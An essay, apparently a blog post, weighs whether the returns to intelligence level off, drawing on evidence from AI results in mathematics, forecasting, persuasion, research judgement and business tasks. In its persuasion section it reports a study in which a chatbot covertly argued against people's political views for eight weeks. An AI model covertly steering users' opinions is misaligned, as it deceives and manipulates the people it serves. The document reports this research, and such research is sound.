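The AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence itself has a limit. In a 2017 essay quoted in Mind Matters (2018), he wrote that there is no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact than someone with an IQ of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported 124.

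These examples prove little, because people with extremely high IQs are so rare. Chollet estimates that about 50,000 people have an IQ of at least 170. Roughly 180 million have an IQ above 130, which is 3,600 times as many. Even if people in the smaller group were a hundred times as likely to make a great discovery, the rest of the larger group would make 36 times as many discoveries. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth is also evidence against Chollet's view, because the top 0.01% outdid the top 1% in research and invention.

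Chollet gave a different argument in March 2026, in posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion (2026). He describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio", meaning how efficiently a mind turns experience into an understanding of new situations. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is round enough. He accepts that clever people are not quite at the limit and that machines have advantages in speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools.

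Towell replies in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* (2026) that people are close to the limit only on the kinds of problems our ancestors faced. We can think about roughly seven things at once. A notebook can store 500 more, but we still have to compare them a few at a time, so we miss patterns that involve all of them. Towell's example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts affect one another. Scientists with supercomputers worked on it for decades before DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict proteins' shapes.

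Chollet could answer that AlphaFold has a larger working memory, which he doesn't count as intelligence. But then we can infer little from his limit about what machines can achieve. If a person learns at 90% of the best possible efficiency, a perfect learner would get only 11% more out of the same experience, but a machine can have thousands of times as much experience.

### Unavoidable error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different reason for believing that people are already close to the limit on many tasks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that chance makes some error unavoidable, and that skilled people make few errors beyond that. They expect AI to far surpass people in relatively few areas, such as chess. They make two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people,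 especially teams, at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Chaotic systems show how hard such a limit can be to push back. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would make the forecast useful for only ten more days.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who work with AI. This comparison can't show whether greater intelligence is useful. For example, someone who copies a computer's chess moves plays as well as the computer, but only because the computer is better at chess than the person.

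### The narrow range of human ability

Much of the evidence that the rewards of intelligence level off, from Terman's study to the Swedish tax records, compares people with other people. Chollet mocked the idea that intelligence gives its owners almost supernatural power over their surroundings. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this is a good description of humans from a chimpanzee's point of view.

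Differences between people may be a poor guide to the rewards of intelligence well beyond the human range. A study of chimpanzees alone might find that the cleverest get a little more fruit than the others, but nothing in its data would point to farming or spaceflight. Data on people therefore can't rule out large rewards beyond the human range, though this doesn't show that such rewards exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that human power comes from knowledge and tools, since people today differ little in their biology from people who had neither. That accounts for the difference between us and our ancestors, but not for the difference between us and chimpanzees, which would not build a rocket even with access to a library. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to placing all minds on one scale. They expect AI to be superhuman at some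 tasks, worse than people at others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make. If they are right, the rewards of intelligence have to be measured task by task.

### More copies and more data

Smith thinks people may be near the maximum in some kinds of thinking. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would sound like any fairly smart person when choosing a restaurant. Smith argues that AI could still greatly raise productivity, for reasons that don't depend on it being much smarter than people.

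The rewards of intelligence may keep rising for machines, partly because companies can copy an AI and partly because AI could learn know-how that no single employee can explain. The German firm Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high. Rivals can't steal this skill because it consists of many small tricks spread among the staff. With enough sensors in a factory, AI could pick up such tricks and test improvements quickly. It might also find regularities too complex for a person to grasp or explain, as language models have done with human speech.

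Smith's case is plausible, but his factory examples are forecasts. Factories also need workers, sensors and trial runs, so the physical bottlenecks would slow them down too.

### How to read the test results

If the rewards of intelligence have levelled off on a task, stronger AI models should do hardly any better than weaker ones, and the best models should do no better than the best people. If stronger models do much better but companies and the economy change little, the more likely reason is slow adoption or a shortage of something other than intelligence. If models still do worse than people on a task, their results can't show that people are at the limit.

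### Mathematics

The clearest result comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI together solved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and 16 times the rate of the best year in that period, which had four.

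Counterexamples, which a fast computer can search for, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

Stronger models clearly do better. Amodei recalls in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic only three years earlier. The results contradict the idea that people were near the limit in mathematics, unless speed and memory explain the whole difference. They fit Jones's prediction that progress would be fastest where research needs no experiments. They don't show how much AI will speed up medicine, because medical research does need experiments.

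### Persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. People who persuade others for a living were therefore well below the limit of persuasive ability.

The result does not quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor. They had already objected to tests based on charitable giving, because people often give willingly. Their prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. Testing that with high stakes would be unethical, so the prediction may remain untested for a long time.

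Even a persuasive machine sometimes has little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot covertly argue against people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Among 3,160 participants, eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single, openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The difference came from how the chatbot approached people, so the weak effect of covert persuasion is weak evidence about the limits of intelligence. Both studies compare AI with people or one approach with another, so they don't show whether a stronger model would persuade more people than a weaker one.

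### Forecasting

Forecasting is a fairer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they named it in advance and anyone can check the answers. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of the best AI bots with a team of its top human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the human team, where 0 would be a tie:

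| Period | Bots' score relative to top forecasters | Statistically significant human lead |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | no |

Four of the ten human forecasters still beat every individual bot in the summer. Other evidence also suggests a tie. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best people, now thinks it is close. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish AI from skilled forecasters on its own benchmark. He works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but the institute's finding doesn't depend on him.

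Stronger models forecast better. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, found that the leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. In the first four tournaments, whether a bot used a leading model mattered more than anything else about it. Adding more bots did not make up for lower quality. In the summer of 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.1 points below the human team, far worse than the top ten bots did.

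Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but it couldn't have failed until very recently. If the bots stay level with the best people for another year or two while models improve at other tasks, that will be good evidence of a limit. The small change between spring and summer could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that progress has stopped. The human standard may also rise, because human forecasters use AI. In one experiment with 991 people, an AI assistant made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

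### How much room forecasters have left

Researchers often grade forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), the top forecasters on Metaculus do 0.13 better than always saying 50%, which gives them a score of about 0.12. A forecaster who is 86% sure every time, and right 86% of the time, would get the same score. Some of that 0.12 is due to chance, but nobody knows how much.

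A 2010 study suggests that there is little room to improve predictions. On American football games, prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, were only 3% more accurate than a simple statistical model. But this may not hold for world politics, because sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched so that games stay exciting. The football markets scored only about 0.04 better than someone who always said 50%, less than a third of the improvement that top forecasters achieve on Metaculus.

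Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, made three rough estimates of the limit on forecasting by comparing it with past advances, including computers' lead in chess. If a market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, he estimates that the best possible AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026) argues that he relies too much on extending the trend. It also argues that he would give Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit if forecasting did turn out to have a limit. The second criticism seems right, because a limit on predicting elections would not be evidence of a limit in engineering.

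AI can be worth a lot in forecasting even without better judgement. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the founder of one company says its bot turned $35 into $2 million on a betting site in seven months. This was partly because a bot can study hundreds of markets a week, which supports Smith's argument about copying. But the founder doesn't expect to repeat this, because the bot has taken most of the easy money and now has rivals. In this case the rewards levelled off because there were only so many bad bets to exploit.

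### Judging research proposals

Models have made much less progress at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model chose the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and one scored lower.

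Stronger models therefore did no better here, an exception to Amodei's claim that AI improves at essentially every mental skill researchers can measure. But the evidence is weak because there were only 92 pairs. Someone guessing would match the experts on 55 or more pairs, about 60%, roughly once in 25 attempts. The original result was barely better than chance, so the newer models may not have become worse.

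People do better than the models, so this result can't reflect the limit of what intelligence can do. Slow adoption can't explain it either, because the researchers gave the models the task directly. The models seem to lack something that experts have, perhaps because there are few clear right answers to train on. The test also limits how well a machine can score, because it measures agreement with experts, and a machine with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

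### Running a business and doing paid work

Running a business requires many decisions over a long time, so small errors can add up. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average, almost ten times as much as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finished with about $570. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so even the stronger model had a lot of room to improve.

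Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office in an experiment called Project Vend. In the first half of 2025 the shop lost money, partly because Claude sold goods below cost. By December, newer models were mostly making a profit. Anthropic had also given them better tools and procedures, so the improvement was not all due to greater intelligence.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, such as design and data analysis. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. Models have become much more capable since then, but even the leading ones fell short when Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work in November 2026.

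The models were given all of these tasks and did not do them well enough. Slow adoption therefore doesn't explain the failures, and neither does a limit on the value of intelligence, because competent people can do the work. A company has good reason not to hand over a job when it can't trust the result, so some of what looks like slow adoption elsewhere may be due to the models' lack of ability.

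### Company profits

In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey's August report, 37% of companies said that AI had affected their operating profit. That share had not risen, although models had improved greatly. If intelligence were the main thing companies lacked, one would expect more of them to benefit as it became better and cheaper.

Studies of workers suggest why progress is slow. Kording and Marinescu report that AI raised productivity by 15% to 56% in some studies of particular tasks or jobs, while Danish workers who used chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. These figures are compatible, because cutting the time for a task by 30% saves only 3% of the week if that task takes up a tenth of it. To save more, a company has to use AI for other tasks and reorganise the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers.

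Kording and Marinescu see the small effects as a sign that the rewards of intelligence level off. But most of these studies measured how much people gained from using chatbots at one point in time, not whether better chatbots would help them more. They also cite a 2025 report that found only 5% of firms had successfully introduced AI tools built for their own business, but that is at least as much a sign of slow adoption as of rewards leveling off.

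The McKinsey figure can't show whether the rewards level off, because it counts companies rather than measuring their gains. A firm that made a little money from AI in 2025 and ten times as much in 2026 would count the same in both years. Profits can also stay flat while AI is very useful, if competition forces companies to pass savings on to customers. A better test would follow companies that have already reorganised their work around AI and measure whether their output rises each time they switch to a stronger model.
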